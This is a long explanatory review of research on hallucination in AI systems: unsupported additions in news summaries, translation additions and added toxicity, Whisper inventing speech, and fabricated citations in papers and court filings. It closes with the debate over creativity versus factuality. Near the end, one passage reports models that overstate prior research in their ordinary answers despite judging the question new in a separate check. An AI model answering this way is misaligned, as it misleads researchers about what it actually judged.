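Of the extrinsic additions, 51% were true. The share falls to 48% if intrinsic hallucinations are counted too. One article, for example, referred only to "Mr Juncker", and BART correctly called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker.

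Cao and colleagues then built a detector to separate true additions from false ones without looking anything up. For each entity e, it hides the entity in the summary and calculates two probabilities:

prior(e) = P(e | rest of the summary)

posterior(e) = P(e | rest of the summary, article)

The prior comes from a BART model that is not given the article. The posterior comes from another BART model, which the researchers trained to fill in hidden entities in the BBC's own summaries, given the article. An entity's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The detector also checks whether the entity appears in the article. It then finds the 20 human-labelled entities with the most similar values and assigns their majority label.

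One article described a chameleon that a dog walker had found at Marl Park, and quoted the animal charity RSPCA Cymru. BART's summary placed the park in Cardiff, which is correct but not in the article. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the probability of "Cardiff" is 0.02 without the article (the prior). The mentions of Marl Park and a Welsh charity might raise it to 0.70 (the posterior). If 17 of the 20 nearest labelled entities are true, the detector classifies "Cardiff" as true. In another summary, BART placed the 2014 Sydney hostage siege at the "Waverley cafe", although it happened at the Lindt cafe. The article gives no reason to expect "Waverley", so the posterior should stay close to zero, where most of the nearest entities are false.

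The mean posterior probability was 0.763 for supported entities, 0.599 for true additions and 0.133 for false ones. The detector did almost as well without the prior probability.

The detector correctly judged whether an entity was true 90.95% of the time. This is only about 6 percentage points better than accepting every entity as true, because about 85% of them were. When the detector had to sort entities into supported, true additions and false additions, it identified only 56% of the false ones. Of the entities it labelled as true additions, 61% were correctly labelled.

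A high posterior means the entity is familiar in this context, which doesn't guarantee that it is true. To see where the familiarity came from, Cao and colleagues trained a second version of the posterior model on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Many true additions that had a high posterior in the BBC version had a very low one in this version, so the knowledge behind them probably came from the BBC training summaries. This suggests two weaknesses. If an office has changed hands since training, the former holder's name could still get a high posterior. And if the training data never mentioned the Canal Street pool, both 1974 and 1991 would get low posteriors, and the detector would reject the true date in summary B along with the false date in summary C.

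### Why one study finds a tenth true and the other a half

The two results can both be true because they measure different things. Maynez and colleagues asked whether everything in a summary was true, while Cao and colleagues judged each entity separately, so they would count one true addition and one false one in the sentence about "Zac Goldwin". If each added detail independently had an even chance of being true, a summary with three added details would be completely true one time in eight, close to the one in ten for the pre-trained model.

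Counting entities also misses some falsehoods. The copying network generated the claim that Goldsmith had been elected mayor of London, but he had only won his party's nomination. The error is in the verb, so counting names, dates and numbers would not reveal it.

The models differed as well. BART was one of the strongest summarisers of its time, while three of the four systems Maynez and colleagues tested had no pre-training. Maynez and colleagues' results suggest that pre-training increases the share of true additions, so some of the gap is probably a real improvement.

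Both studies counted unverifiable claims against the model, so these claims explain less of the difference between their results than one might expect. Cao and colleagues' annotators labelled an entity non-factual if they found nothing online to prove or disprove it. Maynez and colleagues were stricter, requiring supporting evidence and the agreement of all three annotators. Both studies may therefore underestimate how much of the added content was true, especially content about obscure people and local events.

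It is hard to say how much each difference matters. Cao and colleagues converted the older annotations into labels for single entities, but they had to treat any added entity inside a marked passage of a false summary as false. Annotators had often marked an entire summary, so the converted labels don't show which of its details were true.

The two studies are compatible if single additions are true about half the time and summaries with additions are seldom true throughout. This is bad for readers, who can't tell true additions from false ones by reading the summary. These rates apply only to one-sentence news summaries by models from before 2022, whose training data favoured adding details.

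### Summaries by newer models

Later collections contain much less unsupported text. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) compare several sets of human annotations by the share of words inside marked passages. That share was 46.6% for the summaries from Maynez and colleagues' four systems, but 15.4% for FaithBench and 3.0% for RAGTruth, both published in 2024. Huang and Lane warn that the annotation guidelines differed as well as the models, so the drop cannot be attributed to better models alone.

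The rate here also depends on the unit of measurement. In the version of the older summaries that Huang and Lane used, 91% contained a hallucination, compared with 73 to 79% when all three annotators had to mark the same word. In RAGTruth, a rate of 3.0% amounts to about four words in a 124-word summary, which is enough to include a wrong date.

Neither figure separates true additions from false ones. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to do so in *FaithBench*, using 660 summaries by ten models of that year. Annotators could label a passage "benign" if the source didn't support it but world knowledge, common sense or logic did, and a reader would accept or welcome it. In 21% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries, the worst fault was a benign addition. The model ranked fourth out of ten when only unwanted hallucinations counted, and joint seventh when benign and doubtful ones also counted.

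Bao and colleagues chose difficult cases on which automatic detectors disagreed, so the 21% is not a typical rate. Their annotators, half of whom had published research on hallucination, also found the label "benign" hard to apply. Agreement was 0.75 (1 is perfect) when they separated clean summaries from clearly unwanted hallucinations, but 0.58 when they also had to place the borderline cases.

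In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries of news articles from the AI features of Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet, and used a language model to compare every sentence with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%, and the remaining 14.7% were unverifiable. The unverifiable share was 20.1% in Chrome and 9.9% in Edge, so the amount of added material depends a good deal on the product.

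The researchers also examined 880 sentences themselves. The errors came mainly from imprecise wording or supplementary information and rarely from complete fabrication. That is a clear change from 2020, when a model could invent a member of parliament. But "unverifiable" still covers both true background and plausible mistakes, so we can't tell from the 14.7% whether more than half of what current models add is true.

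In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries of five kinds of material with those of five leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They allowed outside evidence when checking the summaries. Human raters judged the human summaries more informative and better supported than every model's, but less fluent than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude.

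Programs then split the summaries into individual claims and checked them. When the programs could consult only the source, human summaries scored higher than the models' summaries on four of the five kinds of material. The exception was popular accounts of research papers, where the human score was 0.689 and the models averaged 0.741. People who write for a general audience explain terms and add background that the paper leaves out, and a check against the paper alone counts all of this as error. Once the programs could also search the web, the human summaries scored higher on these accounts too.

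This is good evidence that a strict check can penalise true content. It is weaker evidence about the models' own additions, because the scores are automatic and GPT-5.4, one of the models under test, judged the claims. The instructions also matter, because the prompt for research papers invited explanations, while the other four prompts forbade any information from outside the source.

### Small additions in translation

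Good translators deliberately add text to explain abbreviations or local customs that a foreign reader would not understand. Linguists call this explicitation. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) examined whether language models do this too, and whether a program can distinguish explicitation from invention. Both work at Language Weaver, a commercial provider of machine translation.

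Some additions in translations from English into Italian were useful. One model expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales" and "DOJ" to the Italian for "Department of Justice". It rendered "A&E", the British term for a hospital's emergency department, as *pronto soccorso*, and "Al's was around the corner" as "Al's shop was around the corner". Professional translators confirmed that such expansions were correct.

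Other additions had less justification. The Dutch version of an English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" named North Korea. The guess may well be right, but the English sentence doesn't name a country, and Vasileva and Sim point out that naming one could be politically sensitive. A view of the sea became "breathtaking", and a large colour screen became large and bright. Such embellishments are common in advertising and almost impossible to check.

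Vasileva and Sim tested a program for detecting small additions in translations. It matches each word of the translation to words in the source and flags any two or more neighbouring words that have no match. The test used 197 English-Italian segments in which translators had identified 22 unjustified additions. The program found 17 of them and missed five, each a single word long. It also raised 59 false alarms, so fewer than a quarter of its flags were correct. A second program, which estimates translation quality, raised no false alarms but found only four of the 22 additions.

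Only three of the 59 false alarms were explicitation in the strict sense. Many of the others came from ordinary differences between languages, such as Italian using three words for the English "get". A program like this must detect additions more reliably before it can separate helpful ones from invented ones. The sample is small, and the segments date from 2023, while the helpful examples come from newer models. The study therefore shows that language models can make both kinds of addition, but not how often they make each.

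### Whether true additions are acceptable

Many researchers still count every unsupported statement as a hallucination, true or not. *LEMON* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors, labels a passage as hallucinated if the source contradicts it or does not support it. This rule is easy to apply and suits readers who want to know what a particular document says. For example, a lawyer reading a summary of a witness statement needs the witness's version, even where it is wrong.

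The more permissive view of Maynez and colleagues suits sports reports and summaries written for a particular audience. Someone reading a match report wants to know what happened and why it mattered, and probably doesn't care which article the background came from. Mistakes in sports reports are also fairly harmless, because the results are public and fans will notice errors. In fiction or scientific brainstorming, few people would want a model that never went beyond its source.

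Cao and colleagues agree that additions can help the reader, but their own figures are a reason for caution. If about half of the added names and dates are false, allowing additions does little good unless someone checks them. The case for allowing them is therefore stronger for a newspaper with fact-checkers than for a browser that shows its summaries directly to readers.

Doctors write down conclusions that nobody said aloud, even though the strict rule seems right for medical records, where an invented allergy or dose could harm a patient. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), from the medical software company Augnito, describes a patient who has burning pain after meals and has taken ibuprofen every day for six months. A doctor would normally record a suspected peptic ulcer, even if neither the doctor nor the patient mentioned one during the visit.

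In one study, a language model wrote notes for 100 recorded consultations. A second model, told to accept only what the speakers had explicitly said, classed 35.2% of the content as hallucinated, compared with 10.4% for human annotators. When the researchers gave the second model a medical reference database and told it to accept reasonable clinical inferences, its figure fell to 9.1%. The model still had to reject any drug, dose or test without a basis in the conversation, and any diagnosis that did not follow from the symptoms.

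Similar averages don't prove that the model and the human annotators flagged the same statements, and Augnito has a commercial interest in a lenient standard. Some of the accepted phrases also seem risky. The model could accept a note that describes a patient as "in no acute distress" if the vital signs were normal, and a later reader might assume that a doctor had observed this. Still, the distinction is useful, because another doctor can check the reasoning that led from the patient's statements to the suspected ulcer, while an invented dose has no basis to check.

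Doctors' own summaries also include facts that are not in the notes. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical students marked unsupported facts in 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients. Such facts are common, but the paper advises against treating most of them as errors, because a doctor may know something that is recorded elsewhere in the file or not at all. A model given only the notes does not have this information, so readers have much less reason to believe the unsupported facts in its summaries.

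## False and offensive output in deployed systems

Human annotators can check a few thousand texts, which is too few to study errors that occur once in a thousand translations. Researchers therefore run a released system on hundreds of thousands of inputs and search the output with a program. They also look for mistakes that have already reached published papers and court filings. Both methods cover far more text than annotation, but they find only errors that a program can recognise or that somebody has noticed.

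### Insults that a translation adds

In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) searched for added toxicity in the output of NLLB, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. They used a version with 3.3 billion parameters to translate HolisticBias, a collection of 472,991 short English sentences, into 164 languages. Most of the sentences, such as "I am a disabled parent", combine a template, a noun and one of nearly 600 descriptions of people. The descriptions cover 13 themes, including ability, ethnicity and sexual orientation.

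The researchers detected toxic terms with word lists that translators had compiled for each language, covering profanities, common insults, hate speech and sexual terms. A translation counts as toxic if it contains at least one listed term as a separate word. None of the English sentences contained a listed term, so any found in a translation had been added. But this method misses hostility expressed without rude words, including the open hatred in some of the English templates, such as "I hate" followed by the name of a group.

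The share of translations with added toxicity ranged from 0% to 5% and was below 1% in all but 13 languages. It exceeded 2% in Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin. The 5% limit is partly artificial, because Costa-jussà and colleagues removed languages with higher rates, whose word lists they considered faulty. They also left out 27 languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Thai, because the program could not reliably separate the words.

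Most of the languages with the highest rates of added toxicity had little training data, but a language's general translation quality did not predict its rate (the correlation was −0.06). Among the themes, nonsense words had the highest rate, at 3.0%, perhaps because they give the model nothing to translate. Terms for sexual orientation were second, at 1.5%.

Native speakers then checked all the flagged translations in eight languages. They also read samples of unflagged translations, drawn from the sentences most likely to cause problems. The confirmed numbers and percentages in the table are calculated from the published counts.

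| Language | Flagged | Confirmed as toxic | Confirmed, % of all translations | Missed, in sample of unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 158 | 158 | 0.03 | 0 of 279 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 49 | 20 | 0.004 | 0 of 280 |
| Chinese (traditional) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 280 |
| French | 898 | 897 | 0.19 | 8 of 276 |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 1,827 | 0.39 | 0 of 271 |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 765 | 0.16 | 0 of 273 |
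| Basque | 4,802 | 4,757 | 1.01 | 7 of 279 |
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 4,951 | 1.05 | 0 of 255 |

Most of the flags in simplified Chinese and over a third of those in Western Persian were wrong, because a listed word can also have a harmless meaning. In traditional Chinese, the list flagged nothing, but the human check found two toxic translations in a sample of 280. The speakers were told to count only variants of listed words, such as a missing plural, and to ignore anything else they personally found offensive. The true rates are therefore probably higher in several languages.

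A few words account for many of the toxic translations. Each description appears in about 780 sentences, so one mistranslated description can count hundreds of times. "Queer" alone led to 218 toxic translations into French, about a quarter of the French total. When the researchers repeated the check on formal, encyclopedia-style sentences, native speakers confirmed four toxic translations into Kinyarwanda, one into simplified Chinese and none into the other languages. A rate of 1% therefore applies to informal sentences about people's identities, and users translating news or manuals will see far fewer insults.

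### Where the insults come from

When the NLLB model translated "I love being chubby" into French, it added a noun that means a female cat and is also a vulgar sexual term. This is an invention, since nothing in the English corresponds to it. In Catalan, the model mistranslated "gangly", turning "a gangly child" into roughly "a bastard child". Costa-jussà and colleagues tried to separate inventions from mistranslations by source contribution, the share of a word's prediction that comes from the source. They took a contribution below 40% as a sign of invention.

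By this rule, about 54% of the toxic words that stood for a description were inventions and about 46% were mistranslations. However, 45% of the harmless words in the same position also had a source contribution below 40%. The average contribution was 40.1% for toxic words and 40.7% for harmless ones. Costa-jussà and colleagues stress that toxic and harmless words differed significantly in 84% of the languages with any toxicity, but with so many sentences per language, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Source contribution therefore can't establish whether the model invented a particular insult, though it may be informative about toxic words in general.

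They also measured how stable each translation was. A stable model translates "gangly" in much the same way whether the sentence is about a child or a grandfather. For each description and template, they compared the translations across 30 nouns and calculated the Gini impurity:

1 − ∑ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of the 30 sentences that use translation i. If all 30 use the same word, the impurity is 0. If half use a masculine form and half a feminine one, it is 0.5, and if all 30 differ, it is 0.97. Translations with a source contribution below 40% and an impurity above 0.9 were toxic 0.60% of the time, twice the overall rate of 0.30%. More than 99% of the translations in this group were therefore harmless, and Costa-jussà and colleagues do not recommend the measure as a detector.

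Some offensive words are correct translations. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper that introduced the NLLB models, includes a translation from Wolof in which the word "idiots" had a source contribution of 0.35, so much of it probably came from the model's learned patterns rather than the source. In a translation from German, "Nazis" had a contribution of 0.77 and was accurate. A filter that deleted both words would correct the first translation but make the second inaccurate. To find added toxicity, a program has to compare the output with the source, as it does to find an unsupported date.

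When a model continues a text freely, there is no source to compare the output with, so researchers measure only its toxicity. The best-known early test is *RealToxicityPrompts*, which Samuel Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. They took about 100,000 sentence beginnings from English web pages, let models such as GPT-2 continue them, and scored the results with an automatic toxicity classifier. Even harmless beginnings could lead to toxic continuations. Those models had not been trained to respond to users, so the results are weak evidence of how current chat models behave.

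### How often large translation models hallucinate

Most hallucinated translations are not offensive, and hallucinations are rare in common languages. Guerreiro and colleagues found that the M2M models hallucinated mainly in language pairs with little training data and when translating out of English. The NLLB models also performed worse when translating out of English than into it. *No Language Left Behind* suggests that this is partly because English is the majority language in the training data, so the models get the most training in generating English.

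Averages for a group of languages conceal large differences between them. When Guerreiro and colleagues made small changes to the source sentences, the largest M2M model hallucinated much more often in Asturian, a minority language of northern Spain, than the smallest one did, although both were trained on the same data. The quality of a model's original translation also barely predicted whether a small change would make it hallucinate, with correlations between −0.03 and −0.01. Users therefore can't assume that a system that has translated well will also handle typing errors.

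In one of these tests, the input was a Whisper transcript of a sentence read aloud, as in an application that translates speech. The researchers discarded about 3% of the transcripts because they contained more errors than the correct transcript had words. Discarding them was reasonable for a test of small changes, but a deployed system would have translated them too, because it has no correct transcript to compare them with.

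Such studies also have limited coverage. Guerreiro and colleagues tested just over 100 of the thousands of language pairs that M2M supports. NLLB-200 can translate in 40,602 directions, but it had no training pairs for 38,162 of them. Rates from the tested pairs may not predict the rates for the rest.

Newer work has begun to cover some of the neglected languages. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, studied translation into English from Sinhala, the largest language of Sri Lanka. They describe a risk specific to this direction, where a model that is weak in Sinhala but strong in English can write a fluent sentence unrelated to the source. Colloquial Sinhala also often omits the subject, which English normally requires, so the model has to supply a person whom the source does not mention.

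No labelled hallucinations existed for this language pair, so the researchers made their own. They corrupted 7,500 correct translations, for example by swapping a name, changing a number or replacing a word with its opposite. A detector trained on these examples distinguished corrupted sentences from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.970, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers removed or shuffled the Sinhala sentences, the detector did no better than chance, so it had been comparing the sentences in the two languages.

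They then ran the detector on the output of eight translation systems. The number of flags varied about tenfold between systems, so the choice of system evidently matters a great deal, but the flag counts are not hallucination rates. The detector flags a sentence if even one word looks suspicious, and some of its training labels marked harmless paraphrases, such as "stated" for "said", as errors. Many of the artificial errors also came from an NLLB model, so the detector may be better at recognising that model's errors than other models' errors.

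### Invented speech in Whisper transcripts

In a 2024 study, Allison Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research archive of speech by people with and without aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke). About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. In 38% of these, the invented text was harmful because it described violence, made false associations or implied a false authority. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) summarises the study.

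Hallucination was more common for speakers with longer pauses, and long pauses are a symptom of aphasia. The people most at risk of a false transcript may therefore find it hardest to correct one. Hospitals, courts and employers may transcribe thousands of conversations, so even a 1% rate could produce many hallucinations, and a reader who has only the transcript can't tell which sentences are invented.

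Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips that contained no speech, mostly everyday sounds. The model output words or numbers for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up about a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another tenth. Whisper also credited volunteer subtitlers by name, which suggests that its training data included video subtitles. One of the rarer outputs was an obscene threat.

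The length of the clip mattered more than the type of sound. Whisper wrote text for 52.1% of one-second clips, 11.6% of ten-second clips and 62.3% of thirty-second clips, and the same sound produced different text when the researchers cut it to a different length. They also added noise before or after the speech in 80 short recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. Whisper then repeated itself or wrote one of its typical false phrases in 0.3% of cases with one second of noise, 11.9% with ten seconds and 44.5% with thirty seconds. This fits the finding about pauses, although these recordings were artificial and the detection method missed less typical inventions.

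Barański and colleagues deleted all repetition and a list of Whisper's most common hallucinations from the transcripts, which reduced the word error rate from 104.8% to 17.1%. Removing the non-speech parts of the audio before transcription reduced it to 8.0%, and doing both reduced it to 6.5%. The list could not include "thank you", the most common hallucination, because people often say it and, as with the dates in summaries B and C, the text alone doesn't show which cases are genuine.

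Whisper is still widely used. According to Zolkepli, people download Whisper large-v3 about 4.6 million times a month, eight times as often as the next most popular open model. Zolkepli tested three versions from OpenAI and two that the company Mesolitica had adapted to Malay. The first three rows of the table show the percentage of clips without speech for which each model produced words. The last two show error rates on real speech. Lower is better in every row.

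| Test | large-v2 | large-v3 | large-v3-turbo | Malay version of large-v2 | Malay version of turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence with faint noise (42 clips) | 85.7 | 61.9 | 59.5 | 35.7 | 16.7 |
| Music (600 clips) | 98.7 | 97.0 | 96.7 | 69.7 | 31.0 |
| Other sounds (1,168 clips) | 98.8 | 89.9 | 80.7 | 76.0 | 9.3 |
| Word errors, clearly read English | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 10.6 |
| Character errors, typical of 58 languages | 9.7 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 105.1 | 125.9 |

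If a lone full stop also counts as output, all three OpenAI versions failed on every clip. Zolkepli notes that this counting rule alone can make published rates for one model on the same audio differ more than tenfold. Large-v3 wrote words for 89.9% of sounds in Zolkepli's test but only 40.3% in the earlier study, a gap the counting rule does not explain. The two studies used different sounds, and Barański and colleagues set Whisper's language to English, while Zolkepli used automatic language detection.

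The adapted turbo model is the least likely to write words when nobody is speaking, because Mesolitica had trained it on recordings without speech, but it has also become worse at transcribing speech. When someone did say one of the phrases that Whisper typically invents, it transcribed the phrase only 41.1% of the time, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli then trained models on both silent recordings and synthetic recordings of these phrases. The best of them wrote words for 2.4% of the silent clips and transcribed 82.7% of the spoken phrases, but it still wrote words for almost half of the real recordings without a voice.

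Developers also train new speech models on Whisper's transcripts. Distil-Whisper and the Japanese Kotoba-Whisper were trained this way, as was NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2, through a large shared collection of transcripts. Developers usually remove hallucinated transcripts from such collections first. Zolkepli argues that the new model is then trained on hardly any recordings whose correct transcript is empty, so it inherits Whisper's fault even though the data contains no trace of it. This is plausible, but the measurements don't test it, because none of the five models in the table was trained on Whisper's transcripts in this way. Canary's developers also added recordings without speech to prevent this problem.

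Whisper's measured hallucination rate can depend heavily on the recordings used to test it. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips on which Whisper produced text when no one was speaking or repeated itself at length. These failures occurred in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which consists of unedited YouTube sound, but in only 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube and podcasts but includes only the parts where someone speaks. The rate was 0.01% for a collection of carefully read speech. A company that tests a transcription product on clean recordings will conclude that it rarely hallucinates, but the product may do so more often when customers leave a microphone on during a break.

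### Invented references in papers and court filings

Invented references are much easier to detect than invented sentences in a transcript whose recording is gone, because anyone can look for the cited work. They are therefore the best evidence of how much false output reaches the public. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint archives and PubMed Central, a library of biomedical articles. The number of references to non-existent works rose sharply after language models came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. They were most common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and in papers by small teams of early-career researchers. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

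A separate audit in *The Lancet* covered about 2.5 million biomedical papers. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, reports that it found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025, and to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), some of whose authors had carried out the audit, reports that 18 of the 30 references in one article on urinary surgery were fabricated.

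The larger total is more than 30 times the smaller, although the smaller covers several years. Yin included preprints, which may have appeared unchecked, while the *Lancet* audit relied on PubMed's identification numbers and probably missed invented references without one. Both audits looked only for works that do not exist, so they would have missed references to real papers that do not support the claims they are cited for. Neither audit measured how common those are.

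An invented precedent in a court filing can affect the outcome of a case. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson combined their own search with those of others and identified over 1,000 filings with hallucinated citations. Growing numbers of both lawyers and people without a lawyer had submitted them. A filing is counted only if a judge, an opponent or a researcher looked up the citation and reported the result, so the increase may reflect more checking as well as more errors. The number of undetected cases is unknown.

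### False answers from current models

The papers in these audits date from early 2026 or before, and many of their authors will have used older models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) tested how well older findings apply to newer models. They repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited claims on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each claim, they fitted a trend to estimate how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026. They classed 22 claims as expired, 17 as weakened, 8 as persisting and 3 as stronger than before.

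The claim that language models fabricate references is out of date. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference. In a commentary called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) interprets the results as showing that the leading models' fabrication rate is at or near zero.

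A claim counts as "expired" even if up to a fifth of the original effect remains in the trend, so a fabrication rate of up to 11% would qualify. Queen and Zou note that some models still invent references. The list of weakened claims includes false answers in specialised fields and invented names of software packages, so these problems have become smaller but have not gone away.

Topaz and colleagues got a much less favourable result on a harder task. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, released between March 2023 and May 2026, to supply the missing reference without searching the web. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four large indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

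Even when a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, it often got the authors wrong. Usually the first author was correct and the model invented the others. The table shows three models that found real papers about equally often.

| Model | Real paper with working identifier, % of responses | Authors correct, % of those papers | Every detail correct, % of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
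| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6 | 78.7 | 54.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8 | 68.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6 | 28.7 | 19.9 |

The newest models in Queen and Zou's test came out a few months later, but the difference in task probably matters more. In a literature review, a model can cite the works it has learned best. Filling a gap in a given passage requires a paper on a specific point, which the training data may have mentioned only once or twice. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was itself a fabrication, so a suitable paper may not always have existed. The prompts also called for full details, which discourages a vague but honest answer.

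Fabrication rates are harder to compare when models decline some requests. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, at 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the requests, with the explanation that it could not supply reliable details. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never declined and had a fabrication rate of 13.0%. The better choice depends on how much trouble a false reference causes and how easily the user can check it.

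A model may also cite real papers and misreport their findings. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers and asked models whether anyone had studied them. When it had to give a verdict, GPT-6-Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. In the rest, it tended to make the question sound partly answered and to overstate the findings of related papers. All six leading systems in the study showed a gap of this kind, ranging from 30 to 90 percentage points.

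Lack of knowledge can't be the main reason for the overstatements, because the models recognised most of them when they checked the full text of the papers in a separate step. Among 22 models that received identical papers, the more capable ones judged the questions more accurately, but their answers differed more from their judgements. The errors also went mostly in one direction. When a question had been answered and the models had the relevant papers, they correctly said so in 88 to 100% of ordinary answers.

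Forty questions is a small sample, and a cautious answer counts as a failure if it does not state that nobody has studied the question, even if it contains nothing false. Still, a researcher who relied on such an answer might abandon a new idea in the belief that it had already been studied. Zyskind got much better results by building the answer from the model's separate verdict and its checks of the cited papers. This way, GPT-6-Astra plainly reported that a question was open in 95% of cases.

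## Tests of whether novelty can be kept and falsehood removed

Some people in the AI industry believe that a model cannot produce original output without also producing false output. In February 2023, Mikhail Parakhin, who was in charge of Microsoft's Bing, wrote "Hallucinations = creativity" in a remark that Willison (2023) preserved on a weblog. He added that a model without hallucinations is "super-boring". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took a similar view that September, as TechCentral.ie (2023) reported at the time. In Salesforce's interview, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he said that much of the value of these systems is "heavily related to the fact that they do hallucinate". He argued that people can already look things up in databases, and that a model limited to completely certain statements would lose "the magic that people like so much".

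Karpathy wrote in December 2023 that "hallucination is all LLMs do" and that it is their "greatest feature" (quoted in Neowin's *Bug or a feature?*). On this view, a search engine has the opposite problem because it never responds with anything new. But he also wrote that an assistant built on such a model does have a hallucination problem, which developers should fix.

*When AI Hallucinates* (Nautilus, 2023) objected that "human creativity and human attention to accuracy and truth are not mutually exclusive". The essay argues that creative work involves both generating ideas and evaluating them. In a brainstorming session, people collect as many ideas as they can and judge them later. A chatbot is good at generating ideas, but a person still has to evaluate them. A supermarket's app that invented recipes without that check recommended a drink that would have produced chlorine gas.

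As Karpathy says, a model writes true and false sentences by the same process, since both come from the same next-token probabilities. But a system that produces fewer false sentences doesn't necessarily produce fewer good new ideas. Altman seems to have wanted both, saying that a model should be "creative when you want and factual when you want". To find out whether that is possible, researchers have to change either creativity or factuality and measure the effect on the other.

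### Temperature, originality and errors

Sampling temperature is the easiest setting to change. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, asked Llama 2-Chat 70B to write a story at seven temperatures between almost 0 and 2. Thirty-six readers rated the stories on five-point scales. Raising the temperature from the lowest to the highest increased novelty by about 0.6 points but made the stories about 0.5 points harder to follow. Both effects were small, and the study used only one prompt and 31 stories.

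In *Shakespearean Sparks*, He, Zhang and Cheng (2025) measured errors directly, using trivia questions with at least three accepted answers. Models answered each question 50 times. They defined hallucination as the share of wrong answers and creativity as the number of correct answers with different meanings. For example, if 40 of the 50 answers are correct and have three different meanings among them, hallucination is 20% and creativity is 3. Raising the temperature of Llama 3 8B from 0.6 to 1.0 increased both. But a model can list several correct answers to a trivia question from memory, without inventing anything, so this is weak evidence about new ideas.

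Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, used models with public training data, which let them check whether a phrase was new. They defined originality as the share of short word sequences in the output that never occur in the training data, and had GPT-4o rate quality. Their novelty score is the harmonic mean of the two:

novelty = 2 × originality × quality ÷ (originality + quality)

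An output that scores 0.9 for originality and 0.1 for quality has a novelty score of only 0.18, while one that scores 0.5 on both has a novelty score of 0.5. As the temperature rose from 0.5 to 2, originality increased steadily but quality eventually fell, so novelty rose and then fell. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) also found a stricter trade-off between novelty and appropriateness at higher temperatures, and rejected GPT-4's answers to 68 of 539 cue words as invalid.

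Further training had a different effect. The table compares OLMo-7B after pre-training with the version its developers then trained on instructions and preferences. Originality here is the share of five-word sequences that are new.

| Task | Quality | Originality |
|---|---|---|
| Finish a children's story | 0.77 → 0.85 | 37.4% → 42.2% |
| Write a line of poetry | 0.39 → 0.62 | 41.3% → 70.5% |
| Solve a practical problem with unusual tools | 0.46 → 0.62 | 52.0% → 55.9% |

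Novelty and quality both rose on all three tasks. The tools task is the most relevant to truth, because its quality score depends on whether the solution would work. The result comes from one pair of models, and a new five-word sequence need not contain a new idea. Still, it shows that the trade-off seen with temperature doesn't always hold. Training can change which choices are most likely, whereas raising the temperature makes every choice more random.

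### Reducing hallucination and measuring creativity

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) applied three methods for reducing hallucination to models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They expected all three to make the models less creative.

In Chain of Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft. DoLa subtracts the predictions of an early layer from those of the final layer, which emphasises what the later layers add. Retrieval puts passages from a document collection into the prompt.

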